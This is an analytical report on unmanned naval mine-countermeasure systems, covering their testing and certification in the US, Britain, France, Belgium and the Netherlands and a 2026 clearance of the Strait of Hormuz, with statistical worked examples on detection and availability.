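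Quantity matters because a system that is often broken needs many spares. If each system is ready for a share *a* of the time, and breakdowns are independent:

chance that at least one of n systems is ready = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

At 29 per cent availability, a commander with two sweep systems has at least one ready only about half the time, and would need nine for a 95 per cent chance of having one ready. At 80 per cent availability, two systems are enough to reach that chance. A certification that counted systems delivered, without allowing for breakdowns, would badly overstate what the force could do.

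The Navy is planning a separate certification for the Indo-Pacific. Burgess, in *Navy Admiral Selects Three Littoral Combat Ships for 2025 Basing*, reports that the Navy plans to base four littoral combat ships at Sasebo, Japan, in 2027. Its last four Avenger-class minehunters are based there. The Navy can't simply reuse the Middle Eastern certification, because the likely mines, the seabeds, the distance to repair yards and the help available from other units all differ. It would need a measured detection rate and a means of neutralisation for each likely combination of mine and seabed, and enough working equipment to clear the required routes in time.

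Dividing the evidence on recognition software by military region is better than assuming that one certificate applies worldwide, but it is still crude. The Middle East command's area includes both the mud of the shallow Gulf and the coral of the much deeper Red Sea, so permission for software to reject contacts without human review would have to specify the type of seabed as well as the region.

### The Navy's reply and the views of former captains

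When DOT&E published its fiscal 2025 findings in March 2026, the United States was at war with Iran and the package's quality had become a public issue. An unnamed Navy official quoted by Military Times called it a sophisticated set of systems that could find and neutralise mines from a safer distance than the Avengers, and said the Navy would not bring its retired ships back. At the end of the month the head of the Navy, Admiral Daryl Caudle, called it "a very, very good package" when "full up", according to Navy Times' *Minesweeping technology in the Middle East is a very good package* (2026). That condition matters because many of the known problems concern how often everything works at once. Caudle also said the best answer to mines was a ship built for the purpose, and named the Avengers.

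Retired officers who had served on minesweepers disagreed with one another. Captain Anthony Cowden told Military Times that a system could reach initial capability and still sweep only, hypothetically, 10 per cent as well as the one it replaced. His reasoning is sound, because initial capability is not a measure of whether a new system matches the old one. Captain Sam Howard accepted that the package keeps sailors out of the minefield, but thought that it lacked endurance and that automation had not yet matched crewed ships.

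Captain Mike Sparks, who commanded an Avenger in the Gulf, was sceptical at first but grew confident as the technology advanced. He recalled that people had also doubted his own ship and that its crew had proved them wrong. That is a reason to keep an open mind, though success with one system does not make success with another more likely. All three have a good sense from experience of what the work demands, but none offered new measurements of the package.

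Ethan Connell, an analyst at George Mason University's Taiwan Security Monitor, made more specific criticisms. He told Military Times that in tests in clear water off southern California, the systems had sometimes reported too many mines and sometimes too few. He also listed parts with no backup, including the lift that moves underwater vehicles, the crane that lowers the unmanned boats into the water and the tow hook on each boat. By his account, preparing for a mission takes about four hours of maintenance and 90 minutes of calibration.

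The Defense Science Board credited the old Avengers with being able to deal with all known types of mine, but each took a crew of more than 80 into the minefield. A navy could reasonably accept slower or less complete clearance to keep those people out of danger. It would need to know how much slower and how much less complete, which the missing tests were supposed to measure.

### How breakdowns limit what crews learn about autonomy

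An unreliable boat slows the collection of evidence about its software. Showing a miss rate below 5 per cent takes 59 clean trials. If a crew can run one trial on each day its equipment is ready, those trials take 59 days with equipment that is always ready, about 74 days at 80 per cent availability and more than 200 at 29 per cent. The money or the ship's time may run out long before then, as the cyber test's funding did.

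Breakdowns can also bias the results. Suppose a crew plans 40 equal searches and equipment failures stop 12 of them before they begin. On the other 28, the software finds 90 per cent of the surrogate mines. The force has then found only 63 per cent of the mines in the whole area:

share of all mines found = 28/40 × 0.90 = 0.63

Testers should report both figures, because a commander who wants to open a lane needs the lower one and an engineer comparing two versions of the software needs the higher one. Even the 90 per cent may overstate the software's performance if rough seas caused most of the failures, because the completed searches would then come mainly from calm days, when sonar images are clearer.

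If a contractor's specialist corrects a sensor setting or restarts a program during a trial, the result measures how the system performs with that specialist on board. The littoral combat ship's crew may have to deal with the same fault in a minefield without that help. Testers can allow for this by recording every intervention and counting a mission as a failure if the crew could not have completed it alone.

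Frequent failures also make it harder for operators to develop trust that matches the system's reliability, as the Defense Science Board wanted. A crew that spends its time repairing a boat rarely sees whether the software is right or wrong. It may distrust a good classifier because the crane keeps failing, or rely on a poor one because the few completed missions seemed to go well.

A navy can begin testing recognition before it has a reliable boat by towing the same sonar from an ordinary vessel over surrogate mines and real clutter, and having operators ashore judge the software's contacts. In 2011, however, the US Navy decided to assess the systems working together on the ship instead of testing each one's full abilities separately. The Inspector General warned that this would not produce enough information about the two helicopter systems. Tests of the complete package are still necessary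 because only they show how much of a minefield a crew can clear using its own equipment and making its own repairs.

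## British, French, Belgian and Dutch programmes: trust given in stages

The US Navy chose to test its mine clearance equipment together on one ship and has not finished. Britain and France started with a small unmanned boat and let it do more by itself after successful trials. Those trials mostly covered how people control the boat and how it avoids hazards, and there is much less public evidence on whether its software recognises mines. Belgium and the Netherlands ordered a new class of ship together with the unmanned systems it carries.

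The Anglo-French Maritime Mine Counter Measures programme dates from a 2010 treaty, according to Scott in *UK receives first MMCM primary system under MHC Block 1*. The French company Thales leads the work, and OCCAR, a European organisation that manages joint arms purchases, runs the contract.

### From crewed boats to control from shore

The Royal Navy began with a separate project, Wilton. *Autonomous Mine-Hunting Systems*, an overview from DE&S, the British defence ministry's purchasing agency, describes a mix of crewed and uncrewed boats with remote command centres. By December 2021 the Navy had three Wilton systems at Faslane in Scotland and had moved one minehunting crew to unmanned boats full time, according to The Maritime Executive's *Royal Navy Takes Delivery of First Anglo-French Minehunting Drone Boat* (2021). That month it received the joint programme's prototype, the 12-metre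 Royal Navy Motor Boat (RNMB) Apollo, with a towed sonar and a portable control centre.

A Navy team, with help from Thales, ran safety trials of Apollo off Weymouth in December 2022, which became public the following June. ADS's *Thales USV completes Royal Navy autonomous mine hunting trials* (2023), a company statement on a trade association's website, describes a shore team taking the boat through a series of tasks while tracking its course and position. The boat's radar, laser sensors and cameras helped the team follow other vessels, and the team could steer the boat away from them by remote control.

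The Naval Authority and Technology Group, a technical authority for naval safety, and the ministry's minehunting programme team observed and approved the trials, as Tringham (2023) also reported. The programme team was the customer, so the Naval Authority's approval carries more weight. Thales believed this was the first British military clearance of its kind. In effect, the approval accepted that people ashore could run an uncrewed boat over a line-of-sight radio link. Thales stated no limits on weather, traffic or distance, and the tests it described did not include finding mines.

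The line-of-sight link limits how far the boat can go. Because the Earth curves, the greatest distance between two radio antennas is roughly:

distance in kilometres = 4.1 × (√height of one antenna in metres + √height of the other)

With a 30-metre mast ashore and a 4-metre mast on the boat, radio range is limited to about 31 kilometres. With a ship's antenna at 15 metres, the limit is about 24 kilometres. A boat working further out needs a satellite link or a relay, or must operate for a time without help from its operators.

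### The 2024 autonomy trial

In July 2024 the Royal Navy announced that Apollo had completed a "Degree 3 Autonomy" trial in Weymouth Bay. Tringham's *Royal Navy MASTT team charts new autonomy milestone for RNMB Apollo* explains that a system at this level can perform most operational tasks independently under certain conditions. The trial covered a narrower range of tasks. According to the Royal Navy's *Future of mine warfare takes steps forward with latest trials* (2024), Apollo carried out a pre-programmed mission, planned its path and avoided hazards using information sent to it. Operators in a control centre watched its data throughout.

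The main change since 2022 was that the boat now worked out how to avoid hazards under the supervision of the shore team, which had done this itself in the first trials. In the terms used for other vehicles, the boat's navigation had moved to supervised autonomous mode. Nothing in the Navy's account suggests that the boat's software gained any new authority over sonar contacts.

The officer in charge called the results impressive, but the Navy did not give the number of hazards or name an outside body that had approved the results. If Apollo had avoided all of 20 independent hazards, for example, its failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The success let the trials team refine the system and prepare to integrate it with Stirling Castle, a commercial ship the ministry had bought in 2023 to carry unmanned boats. Apollo had already been aboard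 in July 2023 for loading trials, which Tringham reported were meant to prove that the ship could host such boats.

In September 2024 the Navy launched Apollo from another commercial-type ship, SD Northern River, in the Firth of Clyde. The depth and coastal currents made this a harder setting than a sheltered bay. According to the Royal Navy's *Autonomous mine hunting technology trialled on the Clyde* (2024), the trial's success meant the Navy would take full delivery of Apollo in about 12 months, once Thales had upgraded it.

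That date slipped. In December 2025 a defence minister told Parliament that Apollo was back with its manufacturer for maintenance and critical updates and would enter service later in 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Unmanned Marine Systems* (2025). In another answer that month, also recorded by Parallel Parliament, he said the Navy had run no trials with the boat since it went back to the manufacturer. Because of the updates, the earlier results may not fully apply to the boat the Navy gets back.

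### Production boats and their evaluation

Thales said in its 2023 statement that it would be able to deliver full operating capability to both countries in 2024. France received its first production boat in December 2024 and a second in October 2025, according to Vos Actualités' *Douze drones de plus* (2026). Britain formally accepted its first, Ariadne, on 27 February 2025. OCCAR (2026) announced the delivery of the second, Adventure, in March 2026, and two more are due.

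Barton (2026), in *UK Royal Navy equips RFA Lyme Bay for unmanned MCM*, describes a complete system as a boat, a towed sonar, a neutraliser and a control centre in two shipping containers. The UK government's *First uncrewed mine countermeasures vessel delivered to UK Royal Navy* called Ariadne an "end-to-end" vessel for detecting and destroying mines. But the neutraliser's charge passed its critical design review only on 25 March 2025, almost four weeks after the Navy accepted the boat. DE&S's account of what the Navy has received lists the boat, the sonar and the control centre, but not the neutraliser.

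Acceptance allowed the Navy to start training with Thales's support. A "thorough Operational Evaluation" was to follow before the systems began active duty. Trials at Portland, on England's south coast, ended in spring 2026. Stirling Castle then carried Ariadne to Gibraltar, where sailors floated it into the dock of the support ship RFA Lyme Bay (Royal Navy, 2026). Lyme Bay also carries underwater search vehicles. The ship left Gibraltar on 26 May to prepare for possible clearance work in the Strait of Hormuz (Inside Unmanned Systems, *Royal Navy Deploys Autonomous Minehunting Systems Aboard Converted Mothership for Hormuz Mission*, 2026).

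The Navy does not appear to have published the results of the evaluation, so it is unclear whether Ariadne sailed because it had passed or because the need was urgent. Parallel Parliament's *Navy* records a ministerial answer that the new systems are in use for "evaluation, training, and operational deployment", which makes the stages harder still to tell apart. An urgent deployment can be reasonable, but it should not count as proof that the equipment has met the Navy's standard.

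The ships that carry the boats also lag behind the technology. The Navy commissioned Stirling Castle in June 2026 (Royal Navy, 2026), nearly a year after it became a warship. Britain has agreed to buy three new mother ships through a Norwegian programme, but the first will not arrive until 2031, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UK growth and security boosted as Royal Navy agrees export deal*. Until then the Navy will depend largely on ships designed for other work.

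### What Lloyd's Register certified

Lloyd's Register, which certifies that ships meet technical standards, issued a certificate for another British boat, RNMB Hydra, in February 2025. Riviera reports that it was the company's first Unmanned Marine Systems certificate for an autonomous boat built for the Royal Navy's mine hunting and sweeping. The code for that certificate covers the design, construction and maintenance of remotely controlled and autonomous vessels, and Lloyd's Register can adapt it to a vessel's size, risk and level of autonomy. The 11-metre Hydra already had a 2024 certificate under the company's Grey Boat Code for government vessels shorter than 24 metres.

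Such a certificate is good evidence that a boat is soundly built and that its owner has a proper maintenance system. Inspectors can establish this from drawings, equipment checks and trials in open water, without laying surrogate mines. Mine recognition depends on other things, such as the sonar, the seabed and the examples used to train the software, so a boat could follow its survey lines safely and still miss every mine.

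The equipment on board can also change while the hull stays the same. Boats of Hydra's type can tow a side-scan sonar, carry sweep gear or launch an underwater vehicle called SeaCat. Retraining the recognition software could make a boat much worse at finding mines without affecting its seaworthiness. An executive of the manufacturer, Atlas Elektronik UK, said certification let users operate the systems "safely and with confidence in their capabilities". The certificate supports the claim about safety, but confidence in mine detection needs separate trials.

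A reliable boat does help clearance by leaving fewer gaps in the search. In the example with 100 mines, perfect coverage would raise the chance of clearing a mine from 0.69 to 0.73. The rest of the shortfall comes from stages the certificate does not cover.

### Sweeping without choosing a target

In July 2025 the Royal Navy accepted three unmanned systems known as SWEEP, which restored a minesweeping ability it had lacked since 2005. Each uses an unmanned boat and small auxiliary boats carrying coils to imitate a ship's magnetic, electric and acoustic signals. Operators control the system from a command centre at sea or on land, according to DE&S. In its announcement, the Royal Navy quotes the programme director calling SWEEP "fully autonomous" but also describes the system as remotely controlled.

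As in all minesweeping, nobody has to decide whether a particular object is a mine, because the boat sends the same signals through the whole lane and the mines that respond explode. This rules out false alarms that send a neutraliser to a boulder.

People still choose which type of ship to imitate and how many passes to make, and both decisions affect every mine in the lane. A mine set for large tankers may ignore the signals of a small warship. Suppose the mines' ship counters are set to ignore anywhere from zero to nine ships, with each setting equally common. If every pass registers, four passes explode 40 per cent of the mines and ten explode them all. Opening the lane after four quiet passes would therefore be a serious mistake, even if the commander had not misjudged any individual object.

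For this reason, letting the boat steer itself along a sweep lane is a much smaller step than letting software reject sonar contacts. Its operators must still keep other vessels away, since nobody knows where the next mine will explode. A person can still decide whether the lane is safe, which adds almost no time.

The Navy said that after acceptance, SWEEP would still need training, operational evaluation and assurance before deployment, and in March 2026 SWEEP courses were still part of a training plan for the next 12 months (Royal Navy, 2026). DE&S had ordered an earlier version in 2014, received it in 2018 and ordered the three production systems in 2020.

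### Where a person approves the explosion

The British and French neutraliser is the Multi-Shot Mine Neutralisation System, made by the Swedish company Saab. It is a reusable underwater vehicle with a cable for power and communication, and it carries up to three charges. Saab's 2019 brochure, *MuMNS*, describes an engagement. The vehicle can travel to a contact automatically, but a pilot steers the final approach by hand. The crew identifies the object through the vehicle's camera. If it is a mine, the pilot attaches a charge to it and releases the charge from the vehicle.

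Scott, in *MMCM neutraliser completes first live firing from ROV*, describes the attachment as a "nail gun". After attaching the charge, the vehicle withdraws to a safe distance or moves on to another mine. A timer on the charge releases a float, and once the float reaches the surface, an operator can detonate the charge with a coded radio signal. A person therefore makes two decisions, first to fix the charge to the object and later to fire it. Barracuda and Saab's vehicle both wait for a command to fire, but the operator has different information with each.

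| Step | Saab's neutraliser | Barracuda |
|---|---|---|
| Final approach | A pilot steers through a cable | Software steers |
| Looking at the object | The pilot can move the camera | Software chooses where to stop |
| Firing command | Radio signal to a float after the vehicle has left | Message through a buoy to the hovering vehicle |
| Latest view of the object | From before the vehicle withdrew | From the vehicle beside it |
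| Checking the result | The same vehicle can return | Another vehicle has to go |

The weak point in Saab's sequence is the delay between identifying a mine and firing the charge. A pilot may correctly identify a mine at ten o'clock, then leave two more charges nearby before anyone sends the firing signal at eleven. The first camera picture cannot show whether a diver has entered the water since it was taken. The operator therefore needs to check the area again, but does not necessarily need a new picture of the mine.

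Saab says the crew can abort a mission until the charge is attached. After that, as with any remotely fired charge, withholding the firing signal prevents the explosion but leaves a live charge to deal with.

The system can also detonate several charges together. If each of three identifications has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one charge is on the wrong object is about 6 per cent. Firing them together saves time, but the operator cannot learn from the first explosion before ordering the next. The crew should therefore be able to leave a doubtful charge out of the group.

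The first live firing from the vehicle was at a Swedish test centre on a lake at Motala in spring 2025. Barton and *UDT 2026* (Sauer, 2026) both date it to May, but OCCAR's *MMCM Neutralisation System* (2025) announced it on 23 April. A remotely operated vehicle attached the charge to an improvised target, and the charge fired successfully. OCCAR called the firing a "high visibility" demonstration to reassure the British and French governments about progress.

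The demonstration showed that the method could work in water but did not establish a failure rate, and formal qualification of the charge had only just begun. OCCAR said the neutraliser would arrive with the programme's final operational capability, and in September 2026 Vos Actualités reported that France still had no service date for mine neutralisation. The British and French boats therefore have a tested way to search for mines but not yet an equally mature way to destroy them.

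### Brest and the 99 per cent claim

On 2 December 2026 the French Navy opened a shore control centre at Brest and renamed its mine countermeasures flotilla there a naval drone flotilla. Sailors at the centre can run several surface and underwater vehicles at once and analyse their data as it arrives, according to Vos Actualités' *La Marine nationale inaugure sa flottille de drones à Brest* (2026). A towed sonar produces six views of the seabed in one pass, which should help when terrain hides an object from one direction. The MiMap software helps operators classify the contacts.

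Naval Today's *French Navy inaugurates first naval drone flotilla* (2026) reports Thales's claim that the complete system classifies mines with 99 per cent accuracy and secures an area up to four times faster. The accuracy figure means little without a definition. In the earlier example of an area with 20 mines and 2,000 clutter objects, software that labelled everything harmless would be right 99 per cent of the time but find no mines. Software that correctly labelled 99 per cent of the mines and 99 per cent of the clutter would achieve an excellent result, finding nearly all the mines with only about 20 false alarms.

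Even on the better reading, the claim would apply only to objects the sonar had already detected. As with Knifefish, its value would also depend on whether the tests used unfamiliar mines and seabeds. No test office or navy appears to have published a figure confirming it.

The number's importance depends on what operators see. A British contract for new Thales command centres includes recognition software that filters raw sensor data so that operators can detect and classify threats faster, according to Baird Maritime's *UK awards £10m contract to Thales for autonomous minehunting centres*. If operators see only the data that the filter passes, the Navy has taken a far larger step towards autonomy than it did in Weymouth Bay.

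Britain is also buying REMUS 620 search vehicles that will work with Neptune, the mission software that can change a survey in progress. The Ministry of Defence's *£142 million Navy investment strengthens UK security and British jobs* describes analysts at a safe distance reviewing sonar data from such vehicles, but does not specify whether they review all the data.

At a trade show in November 2026, a French naval officer said the system was "still at the trial stage". He hoped for a first operational capability along the French coast by the end of the year if all went well, according to Clubic's *Fini les chasseurs de mines avec équipage*. The opening at Brest gave the flotilla a control centre, but the accounts of the ceremony do not mention the system being formally declared ready for operations.

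The French fleet is also incomplete. By September the Navy had ordered only four of eight planned sets of equipment, although it had bought a dozen more drones in July. France has three of the large underwater vehicles it chose in 2016. Vos Actualités reports that this model is now considered obsolete and that eight replacements will arrive between 2028 and 2030.

### A Belgian and Dutch ship outside the minefield

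Belgium and the Netherlands agreed in 2019 to buy 12 ships, six for each navy, with around 100 drones. Each ship stays outside the mined area and sends in equipment from a set the navies call the toolbox. Hock writes that the unmanned boat takes over the role of today's crewed minehunter. The boat can tow a sonar, carry an underwater search vehicle, pull sweep gear or launch the vehicles that identify and destroy mines.

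The navies rejected using a "ship of opportunity", a vessel designed for other work, as the main platform. Britain tested Apollo from such a vessel and uses converted ships. Converted ships are cheaper and quicker to obtain, but a purpose-built ship can have a quiet hull, shock protection and its own weapons. The toolbox can still work from shore or another ship if the navies pack it into containers.

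The machines survey and tow equipment, either by remote control or autonomously. The toolbox has a reusable remotely operated vehicle for identification and a second one for neutralisation, which destroys itself with the mine. Both involve a person directly in the work close to the mine. Hock does not describe exactly when firing is approved. The plan also retains crewed boats, since the otherwise unmanned boat can take a crew to carry divers or explosives specialists.

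Hock treats trust as a balance between two risks. "Operating risk" comes from maintenance, training and immature technology, while "operational risk" comes from the commander's decision to rely on that technology. The programme is meant to mature the machines and build the crews' understanding step by step, through use at sea and in a simulator. Crews need to know how a system works, whether a task suits it and how often it succeeds. A simulator can teach the first two, but success rates measured in it still need checking at sea.

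He also expected the new ships to detect mines at least twice as fast as the old ones. In 2021, the head of the Royal Navy had claimed that new systems found mines five to ten times faster than its existing ships. These figures differ widely from each other and from Thales's "up to four times", and they may rest on different comparisons. Like the speed figures for Project AMMO, none comes with a miss rate.

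Under the original plan, the first toolboxes would arrive from 2023, before the ships, so that crews could train on them. The first ship was due in December 2024 and was to become operational at the end of 2025. Belgium received the first ship, Oostende, in November 2025. The Dutch ship Vlissingen followed on 27 February 2026, according to Baird Maritime's *Royal Netherlands Navy takes delivery of new mine countermeasures ship* (2026). Belgium's Tournai followed in September. The first toolbox did not arrive until around March 2026, after the first two ships.

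That reversal matters more than the 11-month delay to Oostende, because the ship needs the toolbox to do its main job. Hock's schedule allowed a year of training and tests between delivery and operational use. That year would end around March 2027 if counted from the toolbox's arrival. The two navies had been testing prototypes, which should help, but the crews could start building trust in the finished equipment only once it arrived.

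France plans to buy six ships based on the same design, with the first four arriving between 2031 and 2035. The Belgian and Dutch versions carry drones and sonars from the French company Exail, while the flotilla at Brest uses Thales boats. According to Vos Actualités, the French Navy may have to operate both companies' systems for several years. Its crews could share ships and procedures with the Belgian and Dutch navies, but it would need separate recognition trials for each combination of sonar and software.

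## The 2026 clearance of the Strait of Hormuz

The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. From April to August, US forces searched the strait's main shipping lanes, partly with unmanned vehicles, and then declared the lanes clear. They have published no detection rate, and estimates of how many mines Iran laid range from about a dozen to 150. The operation therefore shows how a navy can use unmanned vehicles in wartime, but it provides very little evidence of how well their software recognises mines.

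### From the first mining claims to the August announcement

Iran announced within three days that it was closing the strait. *That sucker is open* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing Israeli and US officials, that the commander of the Revolutionary Guard's navy also ordered mines laid in the Traffic Separation Scheme, the marked lanes that international shipping normally uses. CBS News (2026) reported about a dozen mines in March, but *Navy has cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz, CENTCOM says* (Slayton, 2026) dates the start of minelaying to early April. According to Janes, US forces said on 10 March that they had already destroyed 16 boats that could lay mines.

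A ceasefire began on 8 April. The next day Iran warned ships of mines and recommended a different route. On 11 April US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced the start of the clearance mission in *U.S. Forces Start Mine Clearance Mission in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Two destroyers had passed through the strait, and underwater drones were to follow. PBS's *U.S. says it's clearing Iranian mines* reported that it was still unclear whether Iran had laid any mines, because Iran had spoken only of their "likelihood".

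The accounts diverged further over the next two months. Axios' *Iran deploys more mines in the Strait of Hormuz, sources say* (2026) reported new minelaying in April, when US underwater drones were already at work. In June President Trump said US forces had removed most of the mines. *US Military Hasn't Identified A Single Confirmed Mine In Strait Of Hormuz* cited an NBC News report that searches by aerial and underwater drones had found suspicious objects but no confirmed mines. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, said in June that about 80 mines were in key shipping lanes.

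Iran agreed to remove its mines under a memorandum of 17 June, but the agreement collapsed and heavy fighting resumed in July. On 25 August, Trump announced that the Navy had removed or detonated all mines in the strait's international waters. Two days later, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, made a narrower claim, covering only the Traffic Separation Scheme, as Schuler (2026) points out in *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz*. The same day, the Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant ships on security, warned of drifting or uncharted mines in and near the scheme's lanes and said that surveys and clearance were continuing throughout the strait.

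The dispute has lasted into December. CENTCOM said on 30 November that the main routes were still clear, while Iran has reported a series of tankers hitting mines.

### Who searched and who placed the charges

*How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026) summarises the most detailed account of the operation, which the Financial Times published on 6 September. Small teams worked for four months, mostly at night. Unmanned boats and underwater vehicles searched the seabed with high-resolution sonar. When these found a suspected mine, divers could approach it in inflatable boats and attach a charge. Robotic underwater craft could also destroy mines, but the account does not include how often they did.

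World Israel News' *Navy SEALs carried out secret operation in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that Bill Hamblet, a retired Navy captain who spent years in the Gulf, told the Financial Times that a diver "usually" follows up a sonar contact. He was describing normal practice, so his remark is weaker evidence than a record of this operation. Cooper credited divers, Navy SEALs and aircraft, and the published extracts of his statement do not mention unmanned vehicles. In Axios' *Trump: Mines fully removed from Strait of Hormuz* (2026), US officials said that underwater drones had scanned the lane and that the military had hired private companies to remove or detonate the mines.

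| Part of the operation | Basis | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Navy divers and SEALs | Cooper's statement | Official |
| Aircraft | Cooper's statement | Official, but with no explanation of their role |
| Underwater search vehicles | CENTCOM in April, unnamed officials later | Official, but with no model named |
| Unmanned boats with sonar | Unnamed sources | Press reports |
| Private contractors | Unnamed officials | Press reports |
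| Robotic craft to destroy mines | Unnamed sources | Available, extent of use unknown |
| Equipment from littoral combat ships | Outside experts | Suggestion |

The last row comes from Fortune (2026), which quoted an expert in April on what the ships' uncrewed vehicles and helicopters could do. The Jerusalem Post reports that three US ships normally assigned to mine countermeasures in the Gulf had been in the Indian and Pacific oceans since at least early June. These were presumably littoral combat ships. If so, the August result is not evidence that their largely untested package works. Fabey's article *US Navy forces must wait for ‘uncontested environment' to clear mines* includes a photograph of a Mk 18 search vehicle, but only as an example of what US mine-clearing forces use.

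On this evidence, machines did most of the searching, while people did much of the work beside the mines. This division of work fits the argument for automating decisions that people can still correct, but the Navy may have lacked an alternative. Archerfish needs a crewed helicopter and cannot attack mines close to the surface. The Stimson Center noted that the most promising new American system was still in testing. A diver can exercise judgment right beside the mine, but is exposed to the explosive and, in this case, to Iranian missiles. No American casualties appear in the press accounts.

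The head of the Navy, Admiral Daryl Caudle, had told Congress on 12 May that full-scale clearance "can only be done in an uncontested environment". The US teams never had such an environment, so they used what Hamblet called a "very small, lightweight kind of force" (quoted in Israel Hayom, 2026). Unmanned search vehicles suit such a force because they can work from small boats and do not need a minehunter nearby.

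The clearance was slow, with more than 19 weeks passing between the April announcement and Trump's declaration. An expert quoted in Defense News' *How the US military could clear mines from the Strait of Hormuz* had estimated two or three weeks, and warned that Iranian attacks could lengthen that. Without a record of the hours spent searching, waiting and diving, nobody outside the operation can tell whether faster software would have shortened the clearance.

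### Eleven mines among 200 objects

Cooper did not give a number of mines when he announced the clearance. The next day, Axios reported that US forces had swept more than 200 mine-like objects from the main lane. US officials said that only 11 were real mines and that Iran had properly deployed just a few of those. Three days earlier, Axios had reported more than 100 suspicious objects. The two totals could both be correct, but the difference suggests that officials were counting in different ways.

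If both later figures are right, at most 5.5 per cent of the objects were mines, or about one in 18. That is close to the 6 per cent in the hypothetical minefield described earlier, at its most sensitive setting. A tanker lane justifies a sensitive setting, so the low share does not necessarily mean that the search went badly. But it does make identification important, because a neutraliser that attacked every contact on the list would have used about 190 of its 200 charges on harmless objects.

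Officials have not said whether software flagged the objects on the list, analysts picked them out of the full sonar record, or both. They also have not said when they learned that most of the objects were harmless. If divers or cameras identified each object first, people corrected the search's mistakes before anyone fired. If contractors blew up everything suspicious and then examined the debris, the operation involved little selective approval.

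The number of missed mines is even less certain. According to Harney (2026), in *US Commander Declares Hormuz Shipping Lanes Are Mine-Free*, people familiar with allied assessments believed that Iran had laid 80 to 150 mines and that the US had not cleared them all. A person familiar with the American position called those figures outdated. The 11 mines could represent very different results:

| Mines assumed to have been in the searched lane | Share found if US forces found 11 |
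|---|---|
| 12 | 92% |
| 80 | 14% |
| 150 | 7% |

The two lower rows are probably too harsh, since some mines may have been outside the lane, drifted away or never existed. Analysts cited by the Financial Times found no clear evidence in satellite images for some of Iran's mining claims, and the only confirmed sighting in the newspaper's report was by a Pakistani survey vessel in May. Kevin Donegan, a retired vice admiral who once commanded the US 5th Fleet, had told Fox News in *U.S. Turns To Drones After Retiring Minesweepers To Reopen Strait of Hormuz* that a force first has to check whether a claimed minefield is real.

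Even on the most favourable assumption, that Iran laid exactly 11 mines in the lane and US forces found them all, a miss rate of up to 24 per cent would remain plausible at 95 per cent confidence. The mines may also have been unrepresentative. For instance, a moored mine that never separates from its anchor lies on the seabed and looks quite different on sonar from one floating on its cable. CIMSEC's *Hormuz and the Era of Assymetry*, by two retired Italian sailors, lists moored, bottom and self-propelled mines among Iran's weapons. US officials have not said which types they found.

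A navy can estimate how many mines it has missed without knowing how many the enemy laid, if two teams search the same lane independently before anyone removes anything:

estimated number of mines = found by first team × found by second team ÷ found by both

If the first team finds 11 mines, the second finds 10 and nine are on both lists, the estimated total is about 12. If only four are on both lists, the estimated total is about 28, and many mines probably remain. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to miss the same mines, such as buried ones. To reduce that risk, the second team could use a different type of sonar or approach from another direction. The US has not published a comparison of this kind.

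### What the lack of confirmed mine strikes can show

By early September maritime authorities had not confirmed any mine strikes in the war. On 30 November CENTCOM said that more than 4,000 commercial vessels had crossed the strait under US protection in recent months, according to Eurasia Review's *CENTCOM Forces Destroy Iranian Sea Drone In Strait Of Hormuz*. The total had been about 1,500 in late August. If all 4,000 crossings were independent and no ship hit a mine, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the chance of a strike would be about one in 1,300 per crossing.

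The safe crossings are fairly reassuring about the water those ships used, but much of it was outside the lane that US forces had cleared. Before the August announcement, the US was sending tankers through a southern channel near Oman, where officials counted more than 500 ships in 30 days. Their safe passage is not evidence about mines in the median lane. The crossings are also not fully independent, because escorted ships follow similar tracks and can all pass the same mine at a safe distance. A mine with a ship counter may also let many ships pass before it fires.

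Light traffic also makes the lack of strikes less informative. The Joint Maritime Information Center put normal traffic at about 138 crossings a day in 2025, while US forces assisted only 37 over two days in late August. IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone* reports that by the end of November, ships broadcasting their positions were making 5.4 crossings a day, about 6 per cent of normal on one tracker's count. Ships would also have been fairly safe after a poor search if Iran had laid very few working mines.

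Iran claims that mines have struck ships. On 31 August the Revolutionary Guard's navy said that two mines had stopped a supertanker on a route it considered illegal. CENTCOM denied that any ship had hit an Iranian mine, and the Institute for the Study of War interpreted the claim as an attempt to frighten shipping companies after the US announcement (*Iran Update, August 31, 2026*, 2026). Iranian media had made a similar claim in July, and others followed in October. The latest, on 3 December, concerned a tanker on the southern route, according to News' *Tanker explodes after striking naval mine in Strait of Hormuz, says Iran* (2026).

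Ships have certainly been hit, but the cause is disputed. The Joint Maritime Information Center counted 17 tankers struck in November, but said no official or national authority had confirmed Iran's claims about mines. *Iran Reports More Tanker Blasts Near Strait of Hormuz* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes a 21 November assessment in which analysts suggested that Iranian drones or cruise missiles might have caused some of the earlier blasts. Iran has an interest in blaming mines because they make the American route look unsafe, and the US has the opposite interest.

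Inspecting the damage could settle many of these cases. The projectile that hit the tanker *Al Salam II* on 25 August made a small hole just above the waterline, whereas a bottom or moored mine would normally damage the hull below the waterline. If one of Iran's claims proved true, the largest plausible strike rate over 4,000 crossings would rise to about one in 840. That would still be far below the rate for drones and missiles, which US officials say hit 2 per cent of ships in the month before the announcement.

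### A coalition waiting for the fighting to stop

Britain and France spent the same months preparing a clearance force, but there is no public report that its unmanned systems have cleared a mine in the strait. The two countries' leaders met in Paris on 17 April and agreed to send the force only after a peace agreement, according to Gulf News' *Europe's Navy Eyes Hormuz*. In May, 38 countries gave the plan political backing. By early June, the planners expected to start the mission within days of an agreement between the US and Iran, according to Bloomberg's *UK and France Finalize Postwar Hormuz Mine-Clearing Mission* (2026).

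The British force, with RFA Lyme Bay and its unmanned boats, had reached the Middle East by 24 June (Schuler (2026), *UK Minehunting Force Arrives in Middle East*). Navy divers aboard had trained on a portable remotely operated vehicle that fixes a charge to a mine. Their commander said a basic principle of bomb disposal was to use remote means whenever possible (Schuler (2026), *Royal Navy Deploys New Mine-Hunting Drone as 15-Nation Hormuz Coalition Takes Shape*). The US operation sent divers to the mines, a step the British team was equipped to avoid.

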